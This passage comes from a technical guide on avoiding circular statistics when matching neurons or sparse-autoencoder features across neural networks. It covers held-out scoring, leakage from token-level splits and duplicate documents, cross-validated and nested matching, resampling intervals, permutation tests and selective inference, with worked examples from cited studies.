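A held-out score measures how similar a pair is, but not whether a different sample would have produced the same pair. To check this, the researcher can match the units again using only the scoring half and count how many get the same partner as before, a measure called partner agreement. The second matching is not used to compute the held-out scores.

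If candidate $j$ wins in a random half with probability $p_j$, two independent halves agree with probability

$$\sum_j p_j^2$$

With $m$ equivalent candidates, each $p_j$ is $1/m$, so the probability that both halves pick the same partner, $\sum_j p_j^2$, is also $1/m$. The near-tie unit would get the same partner in both halves 5 per cent of the time. If one of its candidates had a true correlation of 0.50, that candidate would win in 29 per cent of samples and agreement would rise to about 11 per cent. A unit with one clear partner almost always gets the same partner in both halves. For two unrelated networks of 36,864 neurons each, the expected number of agreeing units is one.

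The value $1/m$ is a minimum, because the sum rises whenever some candidates are more likely than others to win by chance. This happens, for instance, when some candidates have rare, strong activations that make their correlations vary widely from sample to sample. Agreement is also measured between matchings that each use half the text, and a matching on all of it would usually be somewhat more stable.

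A unit can have a counterpart even when agreement is low. If the other network contains two near-copies of the same feature, the halves may give different partners half of the time while the held-out score is 0.9 in both. Researchers can distinguish this case from a noisy choice by checking how strongly the two chosen partners correlate with each other.

A stricter approach discards ambiguous units from the start. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) applies an "exclusive" criterion to dictionaries trained on different kinds of text. A pair counts only if its similarity exceeds 0.7 and neither member has another partner above that threshold. This makes sense for the directions compared there, but it would not replace held-out scoring for correlations. In the near-tie example, exactly one of the 20 candidates exceeds 0.5 in about 26 per cent of samples. With a threshold of 0.5, the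 criterion would accept an unambiguous match for the unit in each of those samples.

### How a split leaks

Held-out scoring works only if the errors in the two halves are independent. The most common way to break this condition is to shuffle tokens instead of documents before splitting, which puts tokens from the same text in both halves. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how similar a layer's activations are at two positions in the same text. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity declined more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Sparse autoencoder features also stayed active for longer stretches in those layers, and removing the persistent features weakened the long-range similarity.

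A token shuffle puts part of every document in each half, so the halves share whatever is peculiar to those documents. Suppose that each document has $L$ tokens and that two unrelated units have activations that correlate at $a$ and $b$ between any two tokens of a document. The errors in the halves' estimates then correlate at about

$$\frac{abL}{2+abL}$$

With $a=b=0.1$ and 1,000 tokens per document, this share is 0.83, so scoring on the other tokens removes only about a sixth of the inflation. With 100 such documents and 36,864 candidates, the best chance match would score about 0.046 on the matching tokens and 0.038 on the held-out ones. Assigning each document entirely to one set reduces the held-out score to zero on average. Adding more documents shrinks both scores, but the share of the inflation that remains after a token shuffle depends only on document length and unit persistence.

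Studies that predict brain activity from language models provide a real example. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed scans of people reading short passages, with one scan per sentence. Earlier researchers had shuffled the sentences, so scans from one passage appeared in both training and test data. Under that split, GPT2-XL predicted the scans less well than a model with no linguistic content, which encoded only that nearby sentences have similar scans. The simpler model accounted for 81.5 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7 per cent in the other.

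The leak also changed which layers looked best. Early and late layers scored best under shuffling, but intermediate layers scored best when Feghhi and colleagues kept each passage on one side of the split. Layer scores under the two splits correlated at −0.93 and −0.76. If long documents leak more in deeper layers, shuffling tokens could similarly distort comparisons of match rates between layers.

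Leaks can also lower scores. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) trained classifiers on activations from near-identical pairs of examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in training and the other in the test set, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, well below chance. Splitting by example, which keeps pairs together, raised it to 0.56. The remedy in all these cases is to keep items from the same document, passage or pair on the same side of the split.

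Even a document-level split can put the same text on both sides if the collection contains duplicate documents. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four standard text collections for near-duplicates. They found that 14.35 per cent of validation examples in RealNews had a near-duplicate in the training set, compared with 4.92 per cent in LM1B, 4.60 per cent in C4 and 0.72 per cent in Wiki-40B. The creators of RealNews and C4 had already tried to remove duplicates. One 61-word sentence appeared 61,036 times in C4's training set and 61 times in its validation set.

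If 14 per cent of the scoring text duplicates matching text, the held-out score retains roughly 14 per cent of the inflation, or 0.01 in the near-tie example. The score retains more for a feature that responds to a sentence repeated thousands of times, since all its firings may come from copies. Lee and colleagues removed near-duplicates with MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many short word sequences two documents share, and separately removed any 50-token passage that occurred verbatim in more than one example.

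Overlap measures of this kind miss a short text inside a long one. An article that takes up a tenth of a newspaper issue has an overlap of only 0.1 with that issue, yet the issue contains all of it. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, found this problem in a corpus of old Polish periodicals. After deduplicating the corpus, he measured how much of each of 2,944 held-out documents also appeared in the training text. He moved 180 documents (about 6 per cent) back to the training side because at least half of their content appeared there. For matching, the researcher would measure how much of each scoring document appears in the matching half and move or drop the documents that exceed a limit.

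Duplicates can also arise after the text has passed through the network. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), averaging activations over short or formulaic answers produced identical vectors, some of which appeared on both sides of a split. Classifiers then scored nearly the maximum even on controls built to contain no information. The researchers found the cause by comparing vectors bit by bit, and fixed it by keeping each cluster of duplicates on one side of the split.

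Choosing the threshold or the layer on all the data is a subtler leak. A researcher who computes held-out match rates for 32 layers and reports the highest one has selected a layer on the scoring half. If the layers are equally good and their errors are independent, the reported rate is too high by about two standard errors. Making these choices on the matching half or on a third set of documents avoids this problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for each purpose, including 32,768 tokens for ranking features and another 32,768 for validation.

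Held-out data is also needed when researchers sort results for display. In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, the researchers sorted a similarity matrix to show its structure. They took the 15 images that activated each neuron most, used 7 to order the neurons, and computed every reported correlation on the other 8.

Finally, an autoencoder may have learned quirks of its training text. The features of two autoencoders trained on the same documents may therefore agree more on those documents than on new ones. Splitting the documents into halves afterwards doesn't help, because agreement would be inflated in both halves. At least the scoring half must come from outside both autoencoders' training data, as the evaluation articles in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* did. When a study compares the networks' own neurons, the same caution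 applies to the networks' training text.

### Dividing the text between the halves

More matching tokens help the researcher find the right partner, and more scoring tokens make the score more precise. In Neufeld and colleagues' terms, using a share $\varepsilon$ of independent observations for selection leaves a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the information for the estimate. The table shows three ways to divide 800 observations between matching and scoring. Its second and third columns describe a unit with one candidate at 0.50 and 19 at 0.45. The last column gives the held-out match rate at a threshold of 0.5 when all 20 candidates are at 0.45, so the correct rate is zero.

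| Observations for matching / scoring | Best candidate found | Average held-out score | Standard error of one score | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 / 640 | 16% | 0.458 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 400 / 400 | 29% | 0.465 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 640 / 160 | 41% | 0.470 | 0.06 | 21% |

The average score barely depends on how the tokens are divided, but false matches more than triple from the top row to the bottom. A study that reports a match rate should therefore use more of the tokens for scoring, while one meant to identify each unit's partner for further study should use more for matching. Van Hasselt found a similar pattern with advertisements. Choosing on a very small part of the data and scoring on the rest was by far the least accurate method with 30 advertisements, but almost the most accurate with 3,000, when many of them were nearly as good as the best.

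Equal halves are a reasonable default, and with language models the researcher can usually enlarge both, but rare units can still be a problem. A unit that is active in only five documents has a 1 in 16 chance that all five land in the same half. If the unit is inactive throughout the scoring half, its correlation is undefined because its activations do not vary there. Neufeld and colleagues point out that splitting does not always leave information about the selected quantity in the second part. Dropping such units without comment would change the denominator of the match rate, so a paper should count them separately.

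### Four numbers to report

A study that matches units should report the in-sample score, the held-out score, the optimism and partner agreement. If it reports a match rate, it should give the rate on both halves, with the number of documents in each. For the simulated units discussed so far, the four numbers would be:

| Unit | In-sample score | Held-out score | Optimism | Partner agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
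| No partner among 36,864 candidates, 1,000 observations per half | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 1 in 36,864 |
| 20 candidates at 0.45, 400 observations per half | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 5% |
| One candidate at 0.50 and 19 at 0.45, 400 observations per half | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 11% |
| One candidate at 0.90 and 19 at 0.30, 400 observations per half | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | nearly 100% |

An average over a whole layer can hide all four kinds of unit, so the numbers are more useful broken down by how often units fire or by their in-sample score. A single unit's optimism can be negative by chance, but the layer average should not fall clearly below zero. If it does, the two halves probably contain different kinds of text, and the researcher should check how the documents were divided before interpreting any scores.

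## How does cross-validated matching work, and what must be repeated in each fold?

A single split spends some of the text on matching and the rest on scoring. Cross-validation lets every document do both jobs at different times. The researcher assigns the documents to $K$ groups, called folds, then matches the units on all folds but one and scores the pairs on the fold left out, taking each fold in turn:

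```
assign each document at random to one of K folds
for k = 1 to K:
    R = correlation matrix over all folds except k
    for each unit i:
        partner[i,k] = candidate j with the highest R[i,j]
        score[i,k]   = correlation of i with partner[i,k] on fold k
report the average of score[i,k] over units and folds
```

For one-to-one matching, the researcher finds the best complete pairing on R instead of choosing each unit's partner separately. The rest of the loop stays the same.

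With 800 observations and five folds, each matching uses 640 observations and each score uses 160, but the five scores together use all 800. Suppose one candidate correlates with a unit at 0.50 and 19 others correlate at 0.45. Matching in each fold selects the best candidate about 41 per cent of the time, the same as in a single 640/160 split, but the standard error of the averaged score is roughly 0.03 instead of 0.06. The average still falls a little short of the best available correlation, as any held-out score does.

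### Matching once and then averaging

A tempting shortcut is to match the units once on all the documents, compute each pair's correlation in every fold, and average the results. This corrects nothing. If the researcher standardises the activations over the whole sample, writing $z$ for a standardised activation and $n_k$ for the number of observations in fold $k$, then

$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}z_{ti}z_{tj}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{t\in k}z_{ti}z_{tj}\right)$$

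The average over folds is the in-sample score. If a unit has 20 candidates, each with a true score of 0.45, the best match on all 800 observations scores about 0.50 on average, and so do its five fold scores. That candidate was chosen because its errors added up to a high total, and each fold contributed to that total. Standardising within each fold changes the scores slightly but does not remove the bias.

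Every step that uses the agreement between the two networks must be repeated in each fold. This includes computing the correlations, choosing partners, and applying any filter that keeps units because they match well. Removing duplicate documents and drawing the folds can happen once, beforehand.

The sign of a match also has to come from the matching folds. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the units of 12 language models on 627 sentences. They counted strongly negative correlations as matches too, so they picked partners by absolute correlation on the training sentences, recorded the sign, and applied it to the test correlation. A pair that matched by luck can then score below zero. If they had taken the absolute value again on the roughly 125 test sentences, unrelated pairs would have averaged about 0.07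 instead of zero.

A sample this small needs held-out scoring. With about 376 training sentences and 768 candidates, a unit with no counterpart would still show a best absolute correlation of about 0.17 on the sentences used to choose its match. The effect that de Varda and colleagues report is much smaller, at about 0.02. Their held-out scores between models averaged 0.27 for the models' own units and 0.25 after a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them.

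### The five-fold version of Longon, Klindt and Khosla

Longon, Klindt and Khosla give the procedure as two formulas in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. The training responses of networks $a$ and $b$ determine the assignment,

$$A^*=\arg\max_A\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\rho\left(Y^{\text{train}}_{a,i},\,Y^{\text{train}}_{b,j}\right)A_{ij},\qquad A_{ij}\in\{0,1\},\quad\sum_j A_{ij}=1$$

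and the test responses determine the score,

$$s=\frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\rho\left(Y^{\text{test}}_{a,i},\,Y^{\text{test}}_{b,j}\right)A^*_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if unit $j$ is the partner of unit $i$, so the rule is best matching. Longon and colleagues report the mean and standard error over five folds for all their comparisons.

Their main results use the soft matching of Khosla and Williams. Its formula chooses the weights $P$ that maximise $\sum_{ij}P_{ij}r_{ij}$, with a single set of responses for both the weights and the correlations. But the weights are fitted to data just as a partner is. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) makes this explicit by recasting soft matching as prediction. The weights become probabilities over pairs of neurons, each source neuron predicts the target neuron through their correlation, and the final prediction is the expected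 value over source neurons. A held-out soft score would take the weights from the training folds and the correlations from the test fold:

$$s_{\text{soft}}=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}P^{*\,\text{train}}_{ij}\;r^{\text{test}}_{ij}$$

Longon and colleagues do not give the details of this version, so it is unclear whether they fitted the weights on separate folds. If they instead maximised within each scoring fold, averaging over folds would increase the inflation, because an estimate from one fifth of the data has $\sqrt5$ times the error of an estimate from all of it.

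How much this could matter depends on the experiment. The researchers were testing the effect of superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Two networks could share all their features and still match badly if their neurons mix those features differently. For example, a neuron that combines three features equally correlates at only $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ with a neuron dedicated to one of them. Sparse autoencoders should undo the mixing and raise the scores.

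In the toy experiment, small networks of 8, 16 or 32 neurons learned to reproduce 64 artificial features, each active 10 per cent of the time. Longon and colleagues trained two networks of each size from different random starts. The two networks in each pair shared features but mixed them differently. When the researchers matched neurons by their weights on the shared features, almost every best match was below 0.5. Replacing the neurons with autoencoder features raised the soft-matching score sharply for 16 and 32 neurons, and brought it close to 1 for 32. The score fell for 8 neurons, perhaps because those two networks had few features in common. The researchers scored the matches on about 2 million examples, or 410,000 per fold, so even fully circular scoring would give a feature with no counterpart a score of only about 0.004.

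The second experiment used pairs of image classifiers, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each image supplied one observation per unit. In ResNet50, autoencoder features scored lower than neurons in a middle layer but higher in a late layer. In ViT-B/16, they scored higher in both layers, with the larger gain in the later one. Longon and colleagues show these scores only in plots.

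If the researchers fitted the soft weights within each fold of 10,000 images, a feature with no counterpart among 10,000 candidates could score up to about 0.04, and more if it rarely fired. That bias would favour their hypothesis, because an autoencoder has more candidates than the layer has neurons. However, they included a randomly initialised autoencoder of the same design as a control for size and sparsity, and the extra candidates should inflate its score too.

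### Deleting features that never fired

Longon and colleagues first marked any feature that was inactive on every input in at least one fold. They then deleted these features from the whole dataset and computed the scores in a second pass through the folds. The test folds therefore influenced which features were kept.

Keeping only the folds in which both features fire does not bias the score for unrelated features. Two such features may both fire somewhere in a fold, but that does not make them more likely to fire on the same images, so their expected correlation stays at zero. The selection can bias the score for related features that seldom fire. Suppose two features each fire about once per fold, at constant strength, and half of each one's firings coincide with the other's, so that their true correlation is about 0.5. When both fire in a fold, they are more likely than usual to have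 fired together, and the average correlation over such folds is about 0.63. Including the folds in which only one feature fired, with a correlation of zero, would lower the average to about 0.39.

The effect was probably small. Only about one in ten features that rare would fire in all five folds, so the deletion removes most of the pairs that could cause problems. The researchers removed less than about 3 per cent of features on ImageNet. Even if the deleted features would all have scored 0, or all scored 1, including them would change the average by at most 0.03.

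The rule still makes the set of features depend on the number of folds. If a feature fires on 20 images scattered at random, the chance that at least one fold contains none of them is 6 per cent with five folds and 79 per cent with ten. A safer rule would require a minimum number of firings in the training folds and list separately the features that do not fire in the test fold.

De Varda and colleagues made a similar one-sided selection when they matched language models to brain scans. They kept the 20 per cent of voxels whose responses were most consistent across scanning sessions, computed over all sentences, including those they later used as test data. The criterion involved no language model, so it could not favour one model's units over their rotations, but it did change the size of the scores. In one of two experiments, the models' own units averaged 0.065 on the selected voxels,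 compared with 0.054 after rotation. On all language voxels, the averages were 0.044 and 0.037. The models' own units scored higher than their rotations on both sets of voxels, but quoting 0.065 as the typical match between a model and the language areas would overstate it.

### One procedure, several lists

Each fold produces its own list of pairs, and a unit with several near-equal candidates may have a different partner in each fold. The cross-validated average therefore describes the matching procedure applied to a given amount of text, not any one list of pairs.

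Getting the same partner in different folds is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because the training sets overlap. With five folds, any two training sets share three of their four folds. If a unit has two equally good candidates, matchings on two of these training sets pick the same one about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for matchings on independent halves. With ten folds, the figure rises to 85 per cent, even though the candidates are still equally good.

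Keeping only the pairs on which the folds agree brings the circularity back. Take two tied candidates and two folds. Let $m_k$ be the average of their measured correlations in fold $k$, and $d_k$ the amount by which one leads the other. The two held-out scores are

$$m_1+\operatorname{sign}(d_2)\,\frac{d_1}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m_2+\operatorname{sign}(d_1)\,\frac{d_2}{2}$$

If the same candidate leads in both folds, both scores lie above $m_k$; otherwise, both lie below. These errors cancel over all units. But among units matched to the same partner in both folds, each score is too high by $s/\sqrt{\pi}\approx0.56\,s$ on average, where $s$ is the standard error of one correlation. With 400 observations per fold, this is about 0.02. A study that publishes only the pairs found in both folds needs to score them on additional documents.

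To produce a final list of pairs, a researcher should match once more on all the documents. The researcher can report the cross-validated average with the list as an estimate of how well the procedure does, though it will usually be slightly low because each fold matched on less text than the final run. The correlations from the final run are in-sample scores, so they should not be reported as the pairs' similarities. To give a trustworthy score for each pair, the researcher needs documents that were set aside before cross-validation and used once, at the end.

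To compute a match rate, the researcher should average each unit's scores across folds and then compare that average with the threshold. In the example with 20 candidates at 0.45 and 800 observations, thresholding each fold separately counts about 21 per cent of these units as matches. Thresholding the average would count about 4 per cent if the fold scores were independent. They are not, so the actual figure is somewhat higher.

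### When the settings are also chosen

Cross-validation prevents circularity only for choices made inside its loop. Researchers often try several layers, similarity measures or dictionary sizes and report the combination with the highest score, which inflates the result just as choosing a layer on the scoring half does. Four layers, three measures and three dictionary sizes make 36 combinations to choose from. Lowering the match threshold always raises the match rate, so researchers who tune the threshold usually do so to widen the gap between the networks and some baseline. Tuning it this way inflates the gap too.

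Nested cross-validation puts the choice of settings inside the loop. For each outer fold, the researcher runs a complete cross-validation on the remaining folds for every setting, picks the best setting, matches the units again on all the remaining folds with that setting, and scores the pairs on the outer fold. Here is an invented example with three folds and two dictionary sizes:

| Outer fold | Inner score, small | Inner score, large | Chosen | Outer score, small | Outer score, large |
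|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.40 | Large | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.38 | Small | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.39 | Small | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Ordinary cross-validation averages the outer scores, 0.42 for the small dictionary and 0.40 for the large one, and the researcher reports 0.42. For each outer fold, the nested procedure reports the outer score of whichever size scored higher on the inner folds. These scores are 0.38, 0.39 and 0.40, which average 0.39. The small dictionary led in ordinary cross-validation because it scored 0.47 on fold 1, but the nested procedure doesn't use fold 1 to choose the size it scores on that fold. The inner scores have to come from new matchings. For example, the ordinary score on fold 2 can't be used as an inner score for outer fold 1, because its matching used fold 1.

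De Varda and colleagues used a version that needs less computation, with one validation set in place of the inner loop. They searched for the rotation of a model's units that best aligned them with the voxels. This is a far more flexible fit than matching, since a rotation of 768 units has 294,528 free parameters. In each of ten folds, they left out whole passages of text and reserved a quarter of the remaining passages for validation. They fitted the rotation on the rest, used the validation passages to choose among 50 stages of fitting, and scored the chosen rotation on the passages left out. Over all language voxels, the fitted rotation scored 0.057 and 0.067 in the two experiments, compared with 0.044 and 0.047 for the models' own units. If they had scored the rotation on the sentences used for fitting, such a flexible search could have produced an advantage from noise.

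A researcher who reports every setting does not need nested cross-validation. De Varda and colleagues averaged over layers instead of picking one, and gave separate results at four depths for eight targets. The models' own units beat the rotated ones in all 32 combinations, and significantly in 28. They also repeated the analysis with signed instead of absolute correlations. Every conclusion held except the advantage in the second brain experiment, which became marginal. They traced the difference to the late layers of GPT-2 XL, where all units follow a shared direction with the same sign. If they had published only the stronger result, readers would not know that this finding depends on the choice of measure.

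### Intervals from resampled documents

The $K$ fold scores in cross-validated matching are not independent, because each fold helps to choose the partners that are scored on the other folds. Researchers often compute the standard error from the spread of these scores as if they were independent. In the example with two tied candidates and two folds, the held-out scores correlate at $1/\pi\approx0.32$, because both are high when the same candidate scores higher in both folds and both are low otherwise. A standard error based on the spread is then about 28 per cent too small. This problem does not arise for a unit with one clear partner, because every fold picks the same partner and scores it on separate text.

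Resampling documents gives a better interval. The researcher keeps the fold assignments and each fold's pairs fixed, draws documents with replacement within each fold until the fold has its original number, and recomputes the average score. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the averages form the interval. Resampling tokens would make it too narrow. So would resampling units, because all the units are scored on the same documents and an unusual set of documents shifts many scores together.

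The researcher has to draw the folds before resampling, because otherwise copies of one document could land on both the matching and the scoring side. The interval is also computed with the pairs held fixed. To include the uncertainty in the matching, the researcher has to match again on each resampled set, which is computationally feasible for a random sample of perhaps 1,000 units from the first network.

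An interval from resampled documents accounts for variation across texts but not across networks. De Varda and colleagues instead treated each model as one observation. Over 12 pairs of models, the gap between own and rotated units had a 95 per cent interval from 0.016 to 0.027 and was positive in every pair. But all 12 pairs included the same Pythia model and used the same 627 sentences, so the pairs are not independent, and the interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of sentences. A study that makes claims about both text and networks needs to resample both.

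### Keeping the cost down

With five folds, each token enters four of the five training sets, so a direct implementation that recomputes the correlations for every fold does about four times the work of a single matching. For the largest models that Dravid and colleagues compared, that would turn one day on eight GPUs into about four days.

Most of this work is avoidable, because a Pearson correlation depends only on sums over observations. For each fold the researcher stores the number of tokens $n$, the sums $S_x$ and $S_y$ of each unit's activations, the sums of squares $S_{xx}$ and $S_{yy}$, and the sum of products $S_{xy}$ for every pair of units. Adding these over any set of folds gives the correlations for that set:

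$$r=\frac{n\,S_{xy}-S_x S_y}{\sqrt{\left(n\,S_{xx}-S_x^2\right)\left(n\,S_{yy}-S_y^2\right)}}$$

To leave out fold $k$, the researcher subtracts its sums from the totals. The networks run once and every product is computed once, however many folds there are. The held-out scores come from fold $k$'s table, which already contains the products for the chosen pairs. Nested cross-validation with five folds adds ten training sets, one for each pair of folds left out together, and these also require only subtraction. Trying another layer or dictionary requires new sums.

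Storing a table of products for each fold can take a lot of space. For two networks with 36,864 neurons each, one table has 1.36 billion entries and takes 5.4 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, so five folds take 27 gigabytes. For two networks with 524,288 neurons each, five tables would take about 5.5 terabytes. The researcher can instead work through one pair of layers at a time, keeping only the best candidate so far for each unit and fold. With 16,384 neurons per layer, this takes 5.4 gigabytes for five folds. Subtracting each unit's approximate mean before adding up the products prevents rounding errors from building up over millions of tokens.

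With the same idea, resampling documents takes little compute. Grouping the documents into 200 blocks and storing the five sums for each chosen pair in each block takes about 37 million numbers for 36,864 units. Each resample then adds up the blocks' sums in different proportions, without processing the activations again.

The matching step is harder to speed up. Best matching only scans each row of the correlation table, but one-to-one and soft matching have to solve the whole assignment problem again in each fold. Khosla and Williams give a running time of $O(n^3\log n)$ for an efficient soft-matching solver on networks of $n$ units, so doubling the size of both networks makes the matching in each fold take more than eight times as long. Measures such as mutual information, which Li and colleagues used as a check, cannot be computed from these sums.

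## Can the same activations be reused without circularity?

A researcher who cannot hold out text, or who has only a finished table of correlations, can still account for the search for matching pairs. A permutation test can give a valid p-value but leaves the reported correlation too high. Conditional inference corrects both the p-value and the correlation, but token data fit its assumptions poorly. Shrinkage and the bootstrap lower the correlation, and scoring the pairs by another quantity avoids using the inflated correlation.

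### Permutation tests that repeat the matching

A permutation test breaks the link between two networks, for instance by pairing each token's activations in one network with those of a different token in the other. The researcher recomputes the match score after each of many shuffles. The p-value is the share of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one.

A shuffle test on the same activations is fair only if the researcher repeats the matching after every shuffle. With 1,000 independent observations, a unit that has no counterpart among 36,864 candidates will still have a best match with a correlation of about 0.13 by chance. If the researcher keeps that pair fixed and shuffles only the tokens, the shuffled correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.032. Almost none of them reaches 0.13, so noise looks highly significant. If the researcher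 picks a new best match after every shuffle, the shuffled scores also average about 0.13, and the real score no longer stands out.

Shuffling individual tokens also destroys the dependence between neighbouring activations, so it underestimates how well units match by chance. When neighbouring activations correlate at 0.8, the best chance match in this example scores about 0.28, but token shuffles would give 0.13. A circular shift avoids this error by moving one network's whole series along by a fixed number of steps and wrapping the end round to the beginning, so each series keeps its own pattern over time.

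Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, ran such a test on three models that process video, sound and text together. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of each model and kept the 184 to 190 features per model that best tracked the brain responses of four volunteers who had watched the sitcom *Friends* in a scanner. They then paired the features of two models one-to-one, maximising the total absolute correlation over 13,383 segments of the show, each about 1.5 seconds long. For the test, they shifted one model's series by every number of segments from 670 to 12,713 and solved the matching again for each of the 12,044 shifts. They left out shorter and longer shifts because these would keep the two series nearly aligned.

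| Models compared | Average matched correlation | Highest average in any shift | Average for random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni and Ming-flash-omni-2.0 | 0.526 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| Ming-flash-omni-2.0 and MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.507 | 0.038 | 0.037 |

No shift came close to the real score, so the p-value is 1 in 12,045, the smallest this test can produce. This is good evidence that the two sets of features have something in common, but that is a weak claim. Ten pairs correlating at 0.9 would raise the average over 185 pairs to about 0.05, higher than the score from any shift, even if all the other pairs scored zero.

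The scores in the second column are still in-sample, because Zhang and colleagues chose and scored the pairs on the same segments. Subtracting the shifted score would not fix this, because a feature with one clear partner gains almost nothing from the search. But the shifted score suggests a rough ceiling. If unrelated features gain at most about 0.04, selection probably accounts for no more than a few hundredths of the 0.53.

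Strictly, every selection step should be repeated inside the loop, but Zhang and colleagues describe repeating only the matching, not the selection of features by brain response. This omission should matter little here, because two unrelated features that each reached a correlation of 0.1 with the same brain signal by chance would correlate with each other at only about 0.01.

The low scores in the last column do not show that brain-aligned features are shared more than others. Each random set held as many features as the brain-aligned set, about 1 to 2 per cent of a dictionary. Even if every feature had a perfect counterpart in the other model, a random set of that size would contain that counterpart only 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

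Repeating the matching 12,044 times takes little compute for fewer than 200 features. But for two networks with 36,864 neurons each, every shift requires computing 1.36 billion new correlations. A researcher might run only 99 shifts, which makes 0.01 the smallest possible p-value.

### Conditioning on the choice

Another approach works out how the winner's score behaves, given that it won. García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, write the distribution of data $y$ after selection as

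$$f_S(y;\theta)=\frac{f(y;\theta)\,p(y)}{\varphi(\theta)}$$

Here $f$ is the ordinary distribution when the true parameters are $\theta$, $p(y)$ is the probability that data $y$ lead the researcher to select this particular quantity, and $\varphi(\theta)$ is the overall probability of selecting it. The formula needs a known selection rule, so a researcher who discarded odd-looking units by eye cannot use it, because they cannot write down $p(y)$. García Rasines and Young point out that the problem has no well-defined answer when the rule is completely unknown.

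Best matching does have a simple rule, since a candidate wins if its correlation exceeds the runner-up's. It helps to put the correlations on Fisher's scale, $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, where the error is roughly normal with a standard error of $s=1/\sqrt{n-3}$ whatever the true correlation. Neufeld and colleagues show that, once the runner-up's value is fixed, the winner follows a normal distribution cut off below that value. If the winner's true value is $\zeta$, the chance of a score at least as high as the observed $z_1$, given a runner-up at $z_2$, is

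$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((z_1-\zeta)/s\big)}{1-\Phi\big((z_2-\zeta)/s\big)}$$

In *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024), the selection-adjusted p-value for $\zeta=0$ is the ratio of the smallest p-value among the candidates to the second smallest. A p-value is uniform between 0 and 1 when there is no effect, so the smallest one should be uniform between 0 and the second smallest. The researcher rejects chance at the 5 per cent level if the smallest is less than a twentieth of the second smallest, regardless of the number of candidates.

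A simultaneous test instead tightens the threshold to account for every candidate at once. It can disagree with the conditional test in either direction. With 1,000 observations and 36,864 independent candidates, a simultaneous test at the 5 per cent level requires a best correlation of about 0.147. A unit whose best two correlations are 0.145 and 0.120 fails this test but passes the conditional one, where its ratio is about 0.03. A unit whose best two are 0.160 and 0.158 passes the simultaneous test but fails the conditional one, where its ratio is about 0.7.

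Conditioning also corrects the size of the correlation, because the researcher can find the values of $\zeta$ that the formula does not reject. Suppose a unit's best match among 20 candidates scores 0.52 on 400 observations. The lower 95 per cent bound on that pair's true correlation depends heavily on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's correlation | Conditional bound | Simultaneous bound |
|---|---|---|
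| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

When the runner-up is far behind, the conditional bound is the same one a researcher would compute for a pair named in advance. When the runner-up is close, the bound is nearly useless, and Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that such intervals are infinitely wide on average. Near ties are common in large networks, and they are the cases where a correction is most needed. Sood examines a hybrid of the two methods, which always improves on splitting the error rate between them and taking the better bound, but he concludes that the improvement cannot be large.

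Neufeld and colleagues nevertheless prefer the conditional guarantee. In their simulation of one real winner among null candidates, simultaneous 90 per cent intervals covered the selected value 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 81 per cent of the time when the wrong candidate won. Researchers would therefore be overconfident precisely when they had chosen wrongly. This may be acceptable in a study that claims only that its intervals are right on average over a layer, but it is more of a concern in one that publishes individual pairs for others to examine.

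The same reasoning applies to one-to-one matching, with a different cut-off. A chosen pair stays in the matching as long as its correlation exceeds the best total without that pair minus the best total for the remaining units. In the small matrix with units A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, the optimal matching includes A1–B2 at 0.8. The best matching without that pair totals 1.5, and the other two pairs total 1.1, so A1–B2 would stay in the matching at any correlation above 0.4. The researcher would use 0.4 in place of the runner-up's score. Finding this cut-off requires solving one more matching problem per pair.

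### What token data do to the assumptions

Software by Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), described in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, automates much of the work of deriving such cut-offs. It runs the researcher's own code along a line of hypothetical datasets that differ only in the test statistic. At each comparison in the code, it records the range of the statistic over which the outcome would stay the same. Combining these ranges gives every value of the statistic that would have led to the same choice.

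Marginal screening, one of Katsuoka and colleagues' examples, picks the columns of a data matrix whose products with a response are largest in absolute value. If the columns are the standardised activations of candidate units and the response is the activation of the unit that needs a partner, picking the top column is the same as choosing the best match by absolute correlation. The software returns a p-value that Katsuoka and colleagues prove is exact in finite samples. The researcher can use it to test whether the link is real, but the correlation reported beside it stays as high as before.

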